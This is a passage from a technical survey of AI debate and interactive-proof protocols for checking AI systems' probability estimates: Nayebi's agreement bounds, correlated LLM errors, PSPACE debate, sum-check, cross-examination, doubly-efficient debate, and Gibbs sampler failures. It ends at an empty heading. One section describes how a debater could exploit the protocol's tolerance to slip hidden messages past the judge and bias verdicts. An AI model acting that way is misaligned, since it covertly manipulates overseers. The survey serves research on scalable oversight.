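Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption of a common prior and treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree on M objectives, such as helpfulness or privacy. Each objective is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on which of D possible states is the real one. With high probability, every pair of agents must reach expectations of each objective that are within ε of each other. The distance between their priors, ν, measures how much the agents would have to change their starting beliefs to share them.

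Nayebi proved that in the worst case, any method of communication needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, however intelligent the agents are. Ten times as many objectives cost ten times as much, and ten times as many agents cost a hundred times as much. Nayebi concludes that nobody can align AI systems with a huge list of human values all at once, and that people should settle on a short list. For two systems disputing one probability, M is 1 and N is 2, so this bound amounts to very little.

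The number of states matters more. Nayebi considers a class of protocols in which each bit shifts the agents' beliefs by a limited factor and the agents first construct a common prior. Those protocols need on the order of MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits in the worst case. Nayebi also gives an algorithm that always succeeds, within about

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages. The first term pays for constructing the common prior, and the second for an extended version of Aaronson's conversation. With 300 coins, D is $2^{300}$, and the first term alone is about $8 \times 10^{90}$.

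Belief networks can avoid this problem, because two systems with different priors can compare 1,300 small tables instead of $2^{300}$ probabilities and immediately see where they differ. Nayebi's bound covers priors without this structure, and Nayebi recommends protocols that exploit structure where it exists. Merging two priors also doesn't make the result correct. If one system's probability for y is right and the other's is wrong, the common prior may give y any probability between the two.

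For agents that can only evaluate and sample, Nayebi's algorithm needs time exponential in both D and N. In one worked example, two agents already share a prior and need only be within 1/2 of each other half the time, yet the formula still gives about $10^{10^{13}}$ evaluations and samples. That figure is an upper bound for one algorithm, and a better one might need far fewer. Two agents who answered 1/2 to everything would meet this standard immediately. Most of the computation comes from requiring the agents to pass for perfect Bayesians while they reach agreement.

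Nayebi also proved a lower bound for sampling protocols of this type. If two priors differ by as little as ν, the protocol may have to draw about 1/ν samples before the conversation starts. A difference of one part in a trillion is harmless unless the evidence points to the rare state where the priors differ, in which case it can determine the posterior.

### Agreement is not accuracy

All these theorems are about agents agreeing with each other. Aaronson writes that "whether the agents' expectations agree with external reality is irrelevant" to his analysis. If the shared prior is wrong, he adds, it seems difficult to prove anything. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists two questions that his result leaves open: when agents can reach agreement with limited computation, and when the estimate they agree on is roughly correct.

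Even perfect Bayesians with a correct prior can agree on a poor estimate. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) give a simple example in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*. Alice sees how one fair coin landed, Bob sees another, and they each estimate the probability that the coins landed differently. Each would say 1/2 however their own coin landed, so neither learns anything from the other's estimate, and both will say 1/2 forever. If they told each other what they saw, they would know the answer.

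Frongillo and colleagues proved that this can't happen when the two sides' evidence is substitutable, which roughly means that each piece is worth less to someone who already has the other, as with two thermometers in the same room. Under their version of that condition, Bayesians who nearly agree are also close to what they would believe if they shared all their evidence. The two coins are the opposite case, because each is worthless without the other. A judge who sees two systems converge should therefore ask whether they exchanged their evidence or only their conclusions.

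Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace perfect rationality with conditions that real systems can meet. In their setting, a doctor and a predictive model discuss one patient each day, and each must be calibrated in the conversation. For example, on the days when the doctor said 0.4 and the model answered 0.6, the outcome should have occurred 60% of the time. If both are calibrated, then on all but a fraction δ of days their predictions come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. On those days, their final predictions are also more accurate overall than either side's first ones.

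The method requires both sides to see the true outcome after every conversation, which in the coin game means someone lifts the cup. If outcomes arrive decades later or never, the method has no data to learn from. Calibration is also weaker than accuracy. If y is heads in 60% of a long series of puzzles, a system that always outputs 0.6 is calibrated even if it never looks at the formulas.

*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) proves that, for any prior, when two Bayesians agree, their estimate is at least as accurate as the best linear function (weighted sum) of everything either of them observed. This guarantee can be weak. In the two-coin example, the best weighted sum is a constant 1/2.

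A more ordinary problem is that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. Errors were more similar between models from the same company. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs. One pair with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

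Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. So a judge model that shares the debaters' training may share their errors.

Asking one model repeatedly is no better. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed experiments in which 53 participants put hard questions to models 50 times each. On one set of graduate-level science questions, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of the answers from GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, were the same. Agreement predicted correctness only weakly. In a smaller exploratory check, two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers as OpenAI's models more often than chance would explain. Newer models will have different error rates,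 but for any model, repeated sampling removes random error and leaves any error that all the samples share.

In debate, the most dangerous errors may therefore never reach the judge. If both systems report 0.58 when the posterior is 0.75, there is no dispute to settle. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases where at least one of them is wrong. A low score means that when one model errs, the other usually gives a different answer, which at least warns the judge.

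### How a disagreement shrinks as the judge traces it

When two systems disagree about a claim, a natural strategy is to split it into parts and look for the part where they differ. If their answers are probabilities, the difference can shrink as the claim is split.

Suppose the first system gives the claim a probability of p and splits it on whether x is heads. It gives x heads a probability of w, and the claim a probability of a if x is heads and b if x is tails. Then

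$$p = wa + (1-w)b.$$

The second system has its own numbers p′, w′, a′ and b′, related in the same way. Subtracting and rearranging gives

$$p - p' = w(a-a') + (1-w)(b-b') + (w-w')(a'-b').$$

The first two terms sum to a weighted average of the gaps in the two branches, so their sum can't exceed the larger gap. The last term can't exceed the gap in the weights, because a′ and b′ differ by at most 1. So if the systems differ by δ on the claim, we can conclude only that they differ by at least δ/2 on one of the three parts.

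The dispute between 0.71 and 0.58 could split like this:

| | First system | Second system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is heads | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Claim, if x is heads | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Claim, if x is tails | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claim overall | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

The judge began with a gap of 0.13 and now has three gaps of about half that size. Each part is a probability that can be split again. If the systems start 0.7 apart, the guaranteed gap after ten splits is 0.7/1,024, or about 0.0007. A more careful calculation, which accounts for the fact that no probability can exceed 1, gives a true worst case of about 0.0012.

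Suppose the judge can test a part only by collecting yes-or-no judgments, each "yes" with the correct probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, about $7.4/g^2$ judgments are enough to tell apart two numbers with a gap of g at 95% confidence. That is about 15 judgments for a gap of 0.7, more than five million for 0.0012, and about 16 million for 0.0007. If the judge's "yes" rate is off by a thousandth, no number of judgments can reliably distinguish numbers separated by either of the two smaller gaps.

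The judge can do better by choosing which part to pursue, because small gaps are much easier to detect near 0 or 1 than in the middle. By this formula, telling 0.69 from 0.62 in the table takes up to 1,500 judgments, but telling 0.07 from 0 takes only 43. If the true probability were 0.07, at least one of those 43 judgments would almost certainly be a "yes". Frongillo and colleagues make a related point about two estimates of the risk of a catastrophe, $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-10}$, which differ by only about 0.01 even though one is a hundred million times the other.

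The Bhattacharyya distance is a standard measure of how easily samples distinguish two probabilities. When a disagreement is split into parts, at least one part always keeps half of the original disagreement by this measure. A judge who always follows that part needs roughly twice as many judgments after each split, while following the wrong part can take four times as many. Over ten splits, the number of judgments grows about a thousandfold instead of a millionfold.

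In some disputes the gap doesn't shrink. If the systems agree on the weights, the last term vanishes, and at least one branch has a gap as large as the original. The same happens if the second system treats x as irrelevant to the claim, so that a′ = b′. The gap can also grow. If the systems disagree only about what happens when x is heads, and x is heads with probability 0.2, a gap of 0.13 on the claim becomes a gap of 0.65 in that branch. Tracing works best on disagreements like this, which come from one wrong table or one missing arrow.

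Two systems can agree on the network and still disagree on the weights. Both may accept that x is a fair coin, but w is the probability of heads given the evidence, and computing it is in general as hard as the original problem. The judge can avoid this by asking for the probability that y and F are both true, before conditioning on anything. The weights for x are then exactly 1/2 and 1/2, and a gap between the systems' estimates of that probability persists through every split until all the coins are fixed and anyone can evaluate the formula. But when the evidence is improbable, both estimates are close to zero from the start. With evidence of probability $2^{-40}$, the estimates of 0.71 and 0.58 become joint probabilities that differ by about $10^{-13}$.

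All of this assumes that each system's estimates are consistent, so that p equals wa + (1 − w)b. An approximate reasoner estimates p, w, a and b separately, so they will usually be slightly inconsistent. If its errors are around 0.01, the judge can no longer tell the original disagreement from noise once the gap has shrunk to 0.01. The system that was nearer the truth overall may well be further from it on the part the judge examines. When the error is spread thinly over thousands of parts, even the honest debater may be unable to identify which part is wrong.

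## What debaters with unlimited computing power could prove

A debater that can calculate every probability exactly can easily find the wrong part of an argument. Irving and colleagues' 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have this ability because their computing power is unlimited, while the judge has only polynomial time. It describes which questions the judge can still answer correctly.

### Why debate reaches PSPACE

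In the theorem's version of the debate game, Alice defends "yes" and Bob defends "no". After the last statement, the judge runs a fixed polynomial-time test on the transcript to pick the winner.

Longer games can decide harder questions. If nobody writes anything, the judge must answer alone and can solve problems in P. If Alice writes one statement, she can present a solution for the judge to check, which covers NP. Each further statement moves the game one level up the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the game covers all of PSPACE. The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer, so Alice can always win when the answer is "yes" and Bob can always win when it is "no".

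The mathematics is much older than the proposal to apply it to AI. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) describes a game from work that Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer published in 1981. Two players take turns writing down bits, and a polynomial-time judge names the winner. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

Even a weak judge can settle the result of a computation with $2^{300}$ steps if the debaters repeatedly halve the part in dispute. Alice states the final result and what the machine's memory contains at the halfway point. If her result is wrong, she has made a false claim about at least one half of the computation, and Bob says which. Alice then states the memory's contents at the midpoint of that half, and the process repeats. After about 300 exchanges they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can carry out. Because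 Alice has to write down the memory's contents, the method needs a machine with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues add that the method works only for deterministic computations.

### A counting debate

Counting is a computation of this kind. A machine that goes through all the throws of 300 coins in order is halfway done when x changes from tails to heads. By then it has counted the satisfying throws where x is tails, so a debate about the total becomes a debate about how many satisfying throws have x as tails and how many have x as heads. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. Alice says how many primes are in each half of a range, Bob picks the half she got wrong, and they repeat this until the judge has a single number to test.

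The three-coin formula from earlier, (x or y) and (not x or z), has four satisfying throws. Suppose Alice claims it has five. She has to split the five between throws where x is tails and throws where x is heads, and the judge checks that her two counts add up to five. Bob picks a false count, and Alice has to split it on the next coin.

| Alice's claim | How she splits it | True counts | Bob picks |
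|---|---|---|---|
| 5 throws in all | 3 with x tails, 2 with x heads | 2 and 2 | x tails |
| 3 with x tails | 1 with y tails, 2 with y heads | 0 and 2 | y tails |
| 1 with x and y tails | 0 with z tails, 1 with z heads | 0 and 0 | z heads |

After three rounds, Alice claims that F is true when x and y are tails and z is heads. The judge checks this single throw. Neither x nor y is heads, so the first bracket is false and Alice loses.

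Splitting the five differently would not have helped her. The true counts are 2 and 2, so any two numbers that add up to 5 must include at least one wrong count. If she had said 4 at the start and split it truthfully each time, every throw Bob could lead her to would have confirmed her claim.

With 300 coins the debate takes 300 rounds. In each round the judge adds two numbers of at most 91 digits, and at the end the judge tests one throw. Bob can win even if the total is off by only one throw, because when a count is wrong, at least one of its parts is also off by at least one. When the two systems split their estimates of 0.71 and 0.58, however, the gap between them could halve at every step until nobody could detect it.

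But Bob needed everything in the third column of the table. If he had picked x heads in the first round, Alice's count of 2 would have been true, and she could have won with a false total by telling the truth from then on. If exactly one part is false in every round and Bob has to guess, he catches her one time in eight. With 300 coins, his chance is one in $2^{300}$. To choose correctly in the first round, he has to know how many of the $2^{299}$ throws with x tails satisfy the formula, which is about as hard as the original question.

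Li and colleagues make this point about the 2018 theorem in general. Bob has to find Alice's flawed subclaim himself, which may be much harder than it was for Alice to write her subclaims. This causes no difficulty if both debaters can solve any problem in PSPACE, but if they can't, Alice may be able to win with a false argument whose error neither of them can find.

### From counts to the disputed posterior

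An exact posterior takes only one more round, because a posterior is a ratio of two counts. Alice states how many throws satisfy F with y heads (3) and how many satisfy F with y tails (1), and Bob may challenge either number. If the network's tables contain other probabilities, the debaters can split exact fractions instead of counts, and the judge finishes by multiplying one entry from each table.

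This would also settle which of two estimates is closer. The midpoint between 0.71 and 0.58 is 0.645, so the judge can ask whether the posterior is above 0.645, which is a yes-or-no question in PSPACE. The posterior for coin y is 0.75, so the answer is yes and the system that reported 0.71 is closer.

This dispute is somewhat artificial, because debaters with unlimited computing power would both have calculated 0.75 and could disagree only if one of them was lying. The theorem therefore shows how a judge can deal with dishonesty when the debaters are perfect reasoners, but it doesn't cover honest errors by debaters who can only approximate the answer.

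Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take the theorem to mean that, in principle, a weak judge need not limit what debate can achieve. The limits would come from the debaters' abilities and how well people can train them.

### One prover and a judge who picks random numbers

The judge doesn't need Bob to check a count. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, proved that a single untrusted prover can convince a judge of any correct #P count if the judge makes random choices. They report that theorists had generally believed such proofs could verify little beyond NP. Adi Shamir soon extended the method to all of PSPACE.

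Lund and colleagues worked on a different counting problem, the number of ways to pair off N boys and N girls when only some pairs are allowed. Other researchers adapted the method to counting satisfying throws. Georgetown University's *Lecture 4* explains the resulting procedure, called the sum-check protocol.

Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The three-coin formula turns into

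$$g(x,y,z) = (x + y - xy)(1 - x + xz).$$

This expression equals 1 for the four throws that satisfy F and 0 for the other four, so its sum over all eight throws is 4. Unlike the original formula, it also has a value when x is 5.

The judge first asks the prover to leave x open and add up g over the four combinations of y and z. The correct result is

$$(1 + x)(2 - x) = 2 + x - x^2.$$

The true polynomial equals 2 at both x = 0 and x = 1, matching the two true counts from the first round of the debate. A prover who claims a total of 5 must send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, such as 3 + x − 2x².

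With no Bob to point out which half is false, the judge picks a random number for x, say 5, and calculates the prover's polynomial at that point, which gives −42. The correct polynomial gives −18, so the prover now has to defend the false claim that the sum over y and z, with x set to 5, is −42. Two different polynomials of degree 2 can have the same value at no more than two points, so almost any number the judge could have picked would have left the prover with a false claim. Bob had to know which half was false because he could follow only one, but the judge doesn't need to know, because a lie about either half changes the polynomial nearly everywhere.

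They repeat this for y and then for z. If the judge picks 7 and 2, the last step is to calculate

$$g(5,7,2) = (5 + 7 - 35)(1 - 5 + 10) = -138$$

and compare it with the value that the prover's last polynomial gives. An honest prover's polynomial also gives −138.

In the actual protocol, the judge does all the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime and picks the random numbers from 0 up to that prime. For a prime near a billion, the judge accepts a false count for the three coins with a probability of at most about four in a billion. For 300 coins, the prime has to be larger than $2^{300}$, and the chance of accepting a false count is negligible.

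Sum-check has a big advantage over debate because it works even when nobody disagrees. If two AI systems share a mistake and both report 0.58, they have nothing to debate, but a judge using sum-check would reject the counts behind their answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) argues for single-prover methods partly because debate needs two equally capable systems, at least one of which tells the truth.

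The prover still has to be able to count. Georgetown University's *Lecture 5* estimates that the judge's work grows with the length of the formula times the number of coins, while the prover's grows with $2^n$. It concludes that the prover's workload makes the protocol impractical. The counting algorithms available in October 2026 don't guarantee any saving at 300 coins. A system that sincerely estimates the posterior at 0.71 can't produce the right polynomials either, so it fails the test as a liar would. If neither system knows the exact posterior, the judge rejects both and learns nothing about which is closer.

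### When the judge is a black box

Sum-check also requires a formula that the judge can read. In the last step, the judge calculates g when x is 5, y is 7 and z is 2. The judge can do this only because someone has written out the formula and turned each "and", "or" and "not" into arithmetic.

Suppose instead that each throw of 300 coins described a possible future, and that only a person could say whether it counted as a catastrophe. The person could judge any of these futures, but not one in which x is 5. Li and colleagues say that using sum-check here would require being able to "read the code" behind human judgment, which they consider implausible.

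The counting debate doesn't have this problem, because the judge only has to evaluate one actual throw at the end. The debate theorem therefore relativizes, meaning it stays true if everyone can consult the same black box. Lund and colleagues note that their result does not relativize. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had already constructed a black box for which such proofs are impossible, even for the claim that no solution exists. According to Chen and colleagues, this is why researchers added a second debater. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute holds that a result about interactive proofs has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

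A single prover can still handle some black boxes. Chen and colleagues give protocols for computations that query a black box many times and whose result doesn't change if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. The judge can then check a random sample of the answers. If a single wrong answer can change the result, the judge may have to check them all. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for black boxes with the algebraic form that sum-check uses. They cite other researchers' proof that no single-prover method works for every computation that queries a black box.

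### Rival estimates

Two approximate reasoners need a method that doesn't require exact counts. Estimating a count is hard, but much easier than calculating it exactly. Stockmeyer proved that a randomized algorithm can estimate any #P count within a small relative error if it can get instant answers to NP questions.

A debater that can solve NP problems could therefore estimate how many throws support its side, but it also needs to prove that estimate to the judge. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser invented a suitable test, which Bun (2023) describes with exact probabilities in *Arthur-Merlin Proofs*.

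Suppose Alice says that at least $2^{260}$ throws satisfy a formula. The judge generates 261 random conditions, each of which names some of the coins and specifies whether the number of heads among them must be even or odd. Each condition rules out about half of the throws. The judge then asks Alice for a throw that satisfies the formula and all 261 conditions. If there are at least $2^{260}$ satisfying throws, the probability that such a throw exists is at least 1/3. If there are $2^{259}$ or fewer, the probability is at most 1/4. The judge repeats the test with new conditions and accepts Alice's number if she succeeds at least 7/24 of the time, which is halfway between 1/4 and 1/3. About 1,330 repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to 1%.

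The test can show that a set is large but not that it is small. This would be a serious problem with only one debater, because Alice could prove that many throws support her claim without revealing how many contradict it. A rival debater has a strong incentive to reveal that number.

Suppose Alice defends "y is heads" and Bob defends "y is tails", given that F is true. If $N_1$ throws satisfy F with y heads and $N_0$ with y tails, the posterior odds of heads are $N_1/N_0$. Each debater states the largest power of two that it can prove for its own side. A debater that states twice the true number or more will almost certainly fail the test. One that knows its true number can safely state the largest power of two that does not exceed it, which is more than half the true number. Both stated numbers therefore lie within a factor of 2 of the truth, and their ratio lies within a factor of 4 of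 the true odds.

An error of a factor of 4 in the odds is too large to settle the dispute between 0.71 and 0.58, which correspond to odds of about 2.4 to 1 and 1.4 to 1. *Counting Problems* (Trevisan, 2010) describes a standard way to sharpen such estimates. The debaters argue about several copies of the formula at once, each with its own coins. If one copy has $N$ satisfying throws, five copies have $N^5$, and an error of a factor of 2 in $N^5$ is an error of only 15% in $N$. The judge's odds are then within a factor of 1.32 of the true odds. If the exact posterior is 0.75, the judge's estimate lands between 0.69 and 0.80, so the judge can tell that 0.71 is closer than 0.58. With 300 coins per copy, the debaters have to find satisfying throws of 1,500 coins.

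This is the most encouraging theoretical result for approximate reasoners, because neither debater has to know the exact posterior. Improbable evidence ruins simple sampling, but here the judge just imposes fewer conditions. The method still works when the judge's opinion is a black box, because the judge evaluates only actual throws, though the debaters must be able to find throws that the judge will accept.

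Mistakes also do less damage than in the counting debate, where one wrong choice by Bob can lose him the whole debate. If Bob can prove only a tenth of his true number, the odds shift by a factor of ten in Alice's favor. That would still be a big error, and the judge could not detect it, so the method depends on the debaters being about equally good at searching.

The debaters also have to be very good at finding a throw that meets all the conditions, which is an NP problem. No general method can work with weaker debaters, because estimating the number of such throws is itself NP-hard.

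A second debater reduces the computing power needed even on a simpler question. Suppose Alice says that no throw satisfies the formula. If Bob disagrees, he has to produce a satisfying throw, which is an NP problem, and he loses if he can't. According to Georgetown University, every known way for a single prover to prove Alice's claim requires the ability to solve #P problems. This reduction again depends on Bob searching well and wanting to win, since the judge treats his failure to find a throw as evidence that none exists.

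### How much the judge has to read

Polynomial time can still be far too long for a person. In the counting debate with 300 coins, the judge would have to read 600 long numbers and check 300 additions. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how many bits of the question and the transcript a judge has to read to decide correctly, a number they call the debate query complexity.

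For any problem that debate can decide with a polynomial-time judge, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Conversely, any problem that debate can decide with the judge reading so few bits belongs to the same class. This class is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a short hint that depends only on the question's length.

The proof uses a technique called cross-examination. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes out the judge's entire computation, one elementary step at a time. Each step takes two bits and produces a third. If Alice has cheated, Bob names a step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three bits, the step's two inputs and its result. For a computation with s steps, this comes to

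$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. Checking all the additions and the final throw in the counting debate with 300 coins might take about a million elementary steps. The judge would then have to read about 23 bits.

A judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads 10 bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can reach at most 1,023 different positions. If the answer may depend on any of a million bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading about 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that making random choices would reduce that number by at most about three.

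These numbers measure only the judge's effort. The transcript may be enormous, and the debaters still have unlimited computing power. Bob can easily find a false step in the cross-examination, because he can redo the judge's polynomial-time computation. But the 300 rounds before it are no easier, because he still has to know which of Alice's counts are false.

Cross-examination also assumes that Alice can write out how the judge reaches a decision, which she can do for additions but not for a person's opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is a language model or a human, and whether the small number of bits is still enough when the debaters have limited computing power.

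### The theorems compared

The last row of the table covers doubly-efficient debate, which limits both debaters to polynomial time. This form of debate can establish that a system ran a particular procedure correctly, but not that the procedure gives the true posterior.

| Method | What the debaters can do | What the judge does | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (Irving and colleagues) | Two debaters solve any problem in PSPACE | Runs a polynomial-time test | Any question in PSPACE |
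| Counting debate | Two debaters count exactly | Checks additions and one throw | Exact counts and posteriors |
| Sum-check (Lund and colleagues) | One prover counts exactly | Picks random numbers and reads the formula | Exact counts and posteriors |
| Rival estimates | Two debaters solve NP problems | Sets random conditions and checks single throws | Posterior odds within a chosen factor |
| Cross-examination (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | Two debaters with unlimited power | Reads a logarithmic number of bits | Any question in PSPACE/poly |
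| Single prover with a black box (Chen and colleagues) | One prover works in polynomial time | Checks a sample of the black box's answers | Results that survive a small share of wrong answers |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Two debaters work in polynomial time | Checks a small part of a computation | Whether a system ran a procedure correctly |

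## Checking that an inference procedure was run correctly

In the counting debate, Bob could catch a lie only if he knew counts that nobody can calculate in practice. His task is much easier in doubly-efficient debate, because the dispute is about a computation that Alice has already carried out. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced this method in 2023 in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. It is called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge need only limited computing power.

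### One step out of a million

The parties first agree on a program, which can be ordinary code or a list of instructions in plain language. Some steps may call for a human opinion, such as whether a study has an obvious flaw. The debate is then a form of cross-examination with three moves:

1. Alice writes out every step of the program's run. Where the program asks for a human opinion, she predicts the answer.
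2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it uses, and checks it with at most one question to a person. Bob wins if the step is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

Suppose the program takes a million steps and Alice reports a false result. Bob runs the program himself and compares his record with hers. Alice's record must be wrong at the first line where the two differ, because all her earlier lines are correct. If Alice's whole record is correct, any step Bob names will pass a check.

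This works even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Such a liar can choose where to put the error but can't avoid making one, because a run without errors ends in the true result. Bob finds the error by his comparison, wherever it is.

For a program with T steps, the honest debater's work grows as T log T, only slightly more than the work of running the program. The judge's work grows as ℓ log T, where ℓ is the length of a question to a person. The log T factor again comes from specifying positions in the record. The number of human judgments does not depend on the program's length. In a long legal contract, for example, a person would read only the disputed passage.

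These demands apply during training, when people answer the judge's questions. After training, no person takes part, and the system accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. If both debaters predict the same wrong human answer, nobody will notice.

### When people would answer differently

People often disagree about whether a study has an obvious flaw, so the 2024 version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* treats a human judgment as the answer of a randomly chosen person. The correct entry for a step that relies on human judgment is then a probability, and the paper changes the protocol to account for this.

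For example, a program might review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. At one step, Alice says a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study with probability 0.75. She and Bob then each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, so 0.62 and 0.85 give 0.47. Because this is below 0.75, the study is recorded as flawed, and the program leaves it out.

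The result is uniformly random if either debater picks at random, so neither can control it. Without this rule, Alice could state every probability correctly and still choose whichever answer suited her each time.

Bob may object to any probability Alice states. If he does, the judge asks many people the question and compares the share who answer "yes" with her probability. Alice wins if the two are close enough, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never objects, the last entry in the record is the verdict.

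If the program would answer "yes" with probability at least 2/3, an honest Alice wins at least 3/5 of the time. If that probability is at most 1/3, Alice wins at most 2/5 of the time against an honest Bob. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes mistakes rarer. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a proof of the protocol's correctness in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step.

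Small errors in the stated probabilities can add up over a long run, so the theorem needs a limit on how sensitive the program is to them. A program is K-Lipschitz if changing every answer's probability by at most η changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than Kη. Suppose a program surveys 1,000 people who would all answer "no", and each answer has a 0.001 chance of coming out as "yes" by mistake. If the program reports one randomly chosen answer, it is wrong with probability 0.001, so K is about 1, but if it reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, it is wrong with probability 0.43, so K is at least 430.

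The judge has to measure disputed probabilities K times more finely, which takes K² times as many answers. With the constants in the original proof, Alice's number must be within 1/(600K) of the measured share, and the judge collects about

$$20{,}000{,}000 \times K^2$$

answers to settle one dispute. Even with K equal to 1, this saves human effort only if the program would otherwise ask more than 20 million questions. A tighter proof could probably reduce the constant, but the judge would still gain nothing once K approached the square root of T.

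*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that when K is 1, the tolerance also lets Alice shift every probability by just under 1/2,400 with almost no effect on her chance of winning. The shifts hardly affect the verdict, but over many rounds they can carry a hidden message. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, Alice could slant the record to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Letting Bob also object to the average shift over a window of recent rounds would partly fix this. By the paper's theorem, a window of 256 rounds is enough to catch a constant shift of 1/2,400, but the judge then has to check the whole window.

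*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out a more basic limit, which is that these theorems define what is correct by human judgments. If everyone the judge asks believes that a bent coin is fair, Alice wins by calling it fair.

### Checking a sampler

A Gibbs sampler is a common method of approximate inference, and its steps suit this kind of debate. It keeps the observed variables at their observed values and gives the others arbitrary starting values. It then makes many passes, called sweeps, through the unobserved variables, redrawing each one from its probability distribution given the current values of all the other variables. After many sweeps, the sampler reports how often the claim was true. Every sweep is consistent with the evidence, so the sampler doesn't have to discard draws when the evidence is improbable.

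Each redraw needs only a small calculation, using the variable's own probability table and the tables of the variables its arrows point to. With the three coins and the evidence that F is true, the sampler might start with all three heads. When it redraws y, F stays true either way, so the local probability of heads is 1/2. If x were tails, y would have to be heads to keep F true, so the local probability would be 1. The sampler can reach all four satisfying throws by changing one coin at a time, and over a long run the share of sweeps with y heads approaches the correct posterior of 3/4.

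Suppose Alice wants a lower number and writes 1/2 at a step where x is tails. Bob points to that step. The judge sets x and y to tails in the formula, finds that F is false, and rules against Alice.

The debaters should fix the starting values, the order of the redraws and the number of sweeps before they jointly choose the random numbers. Otherwise Alice could try a hundred starting points, or stop when the average suited her, and present a run in which every step is correct. Once all of these are fixed, the run has only one possible outcome, and the simple version of the protocol applies. The judge can look up all the necessary probabilities in the network's tables without asking anyone for an opinion. With 300 coins and 10,000 sweeps, the judge checks one of the three million redraws in the record.

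### A faultless run that gives the wrong answer

The debate can establish that Alice made every redraw correctly and used the right local probabilities, but not that she made enough redraws for the average to be close to the posterior.

Consider two fair coins, A and B, and a sensor that reports whether they landed the same way. The sensor is wrong once in a billion times. The disputed claim, C, has a probability of 0.99 if A is heads and 0.01 if A is tails. The evidence is that the sensor reports a match. This favors neither heads nor tails, so the posterior of C is

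$$\tfrac12 \times 0.99 + \tfrac12 \times 0.01 = 0.5.$$

Now start a Gibbs sampler with both coins heads and C true. These are the correct local probabilities:

| Variable redrawn | Current values of the others | Chance that it changes |
|---|---|---|
| A | B is heads, C is true | 1 in 99 billion |
| B | A is heads, C is true | 1 in a billion |
| C | A and B are heads | 1 in 100 |

To get from two heads to two tails, the sampler has to pass through a state in which the coins differ, and the sensor's report makes such states extremely improbable. The sampler makes this move about twice in a billion sweeps, counting the sweeps in which C is false, when A is more likely to change. A run of a million sweeps has a 99.8% chance of never including the move, in which case the sampler reports about 0.99.

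Another system that starts with both coins tails will almost certainly report about 0.01. Both systems have the same network and evidence, and both ran the procedure correctly. In a debate about either run, Bob has no wrong step to point to, even though each estimate is off by 0.49.

The example has so few variables that anyone can calculate the right answer, but the same problem can occur in a network where exact calculation is infeasible. Chin and Cooper (2013), in *Stochastic Simulation of Bayesian Belief Networks*, found that parts of a network can stay fixed through many rounds of a sampler of this kind, and that a stronger dependency between two variables can make the delay arbitrarily long. In the example, a more reliable sensor would lengthen the delay, and with a perfect sensor no number of sweeps would be enough. *Prune Sampling* (2019) gives a similar example, in which a deterministic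 relation between variables confines a Gibbs sampler to part of the possible states.

The problem gets worse if the local probabilities come from human judgments instead of written tables. Adding one in a million to each coin's chance of changing would reduce the probability that C is true after a million sweeps from 0.99 to about 0.51. K is therefore at least 470,000, and the judge would need more than $10^{18}$ answers to settle one disputed step.

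### Was the procedure suitable?

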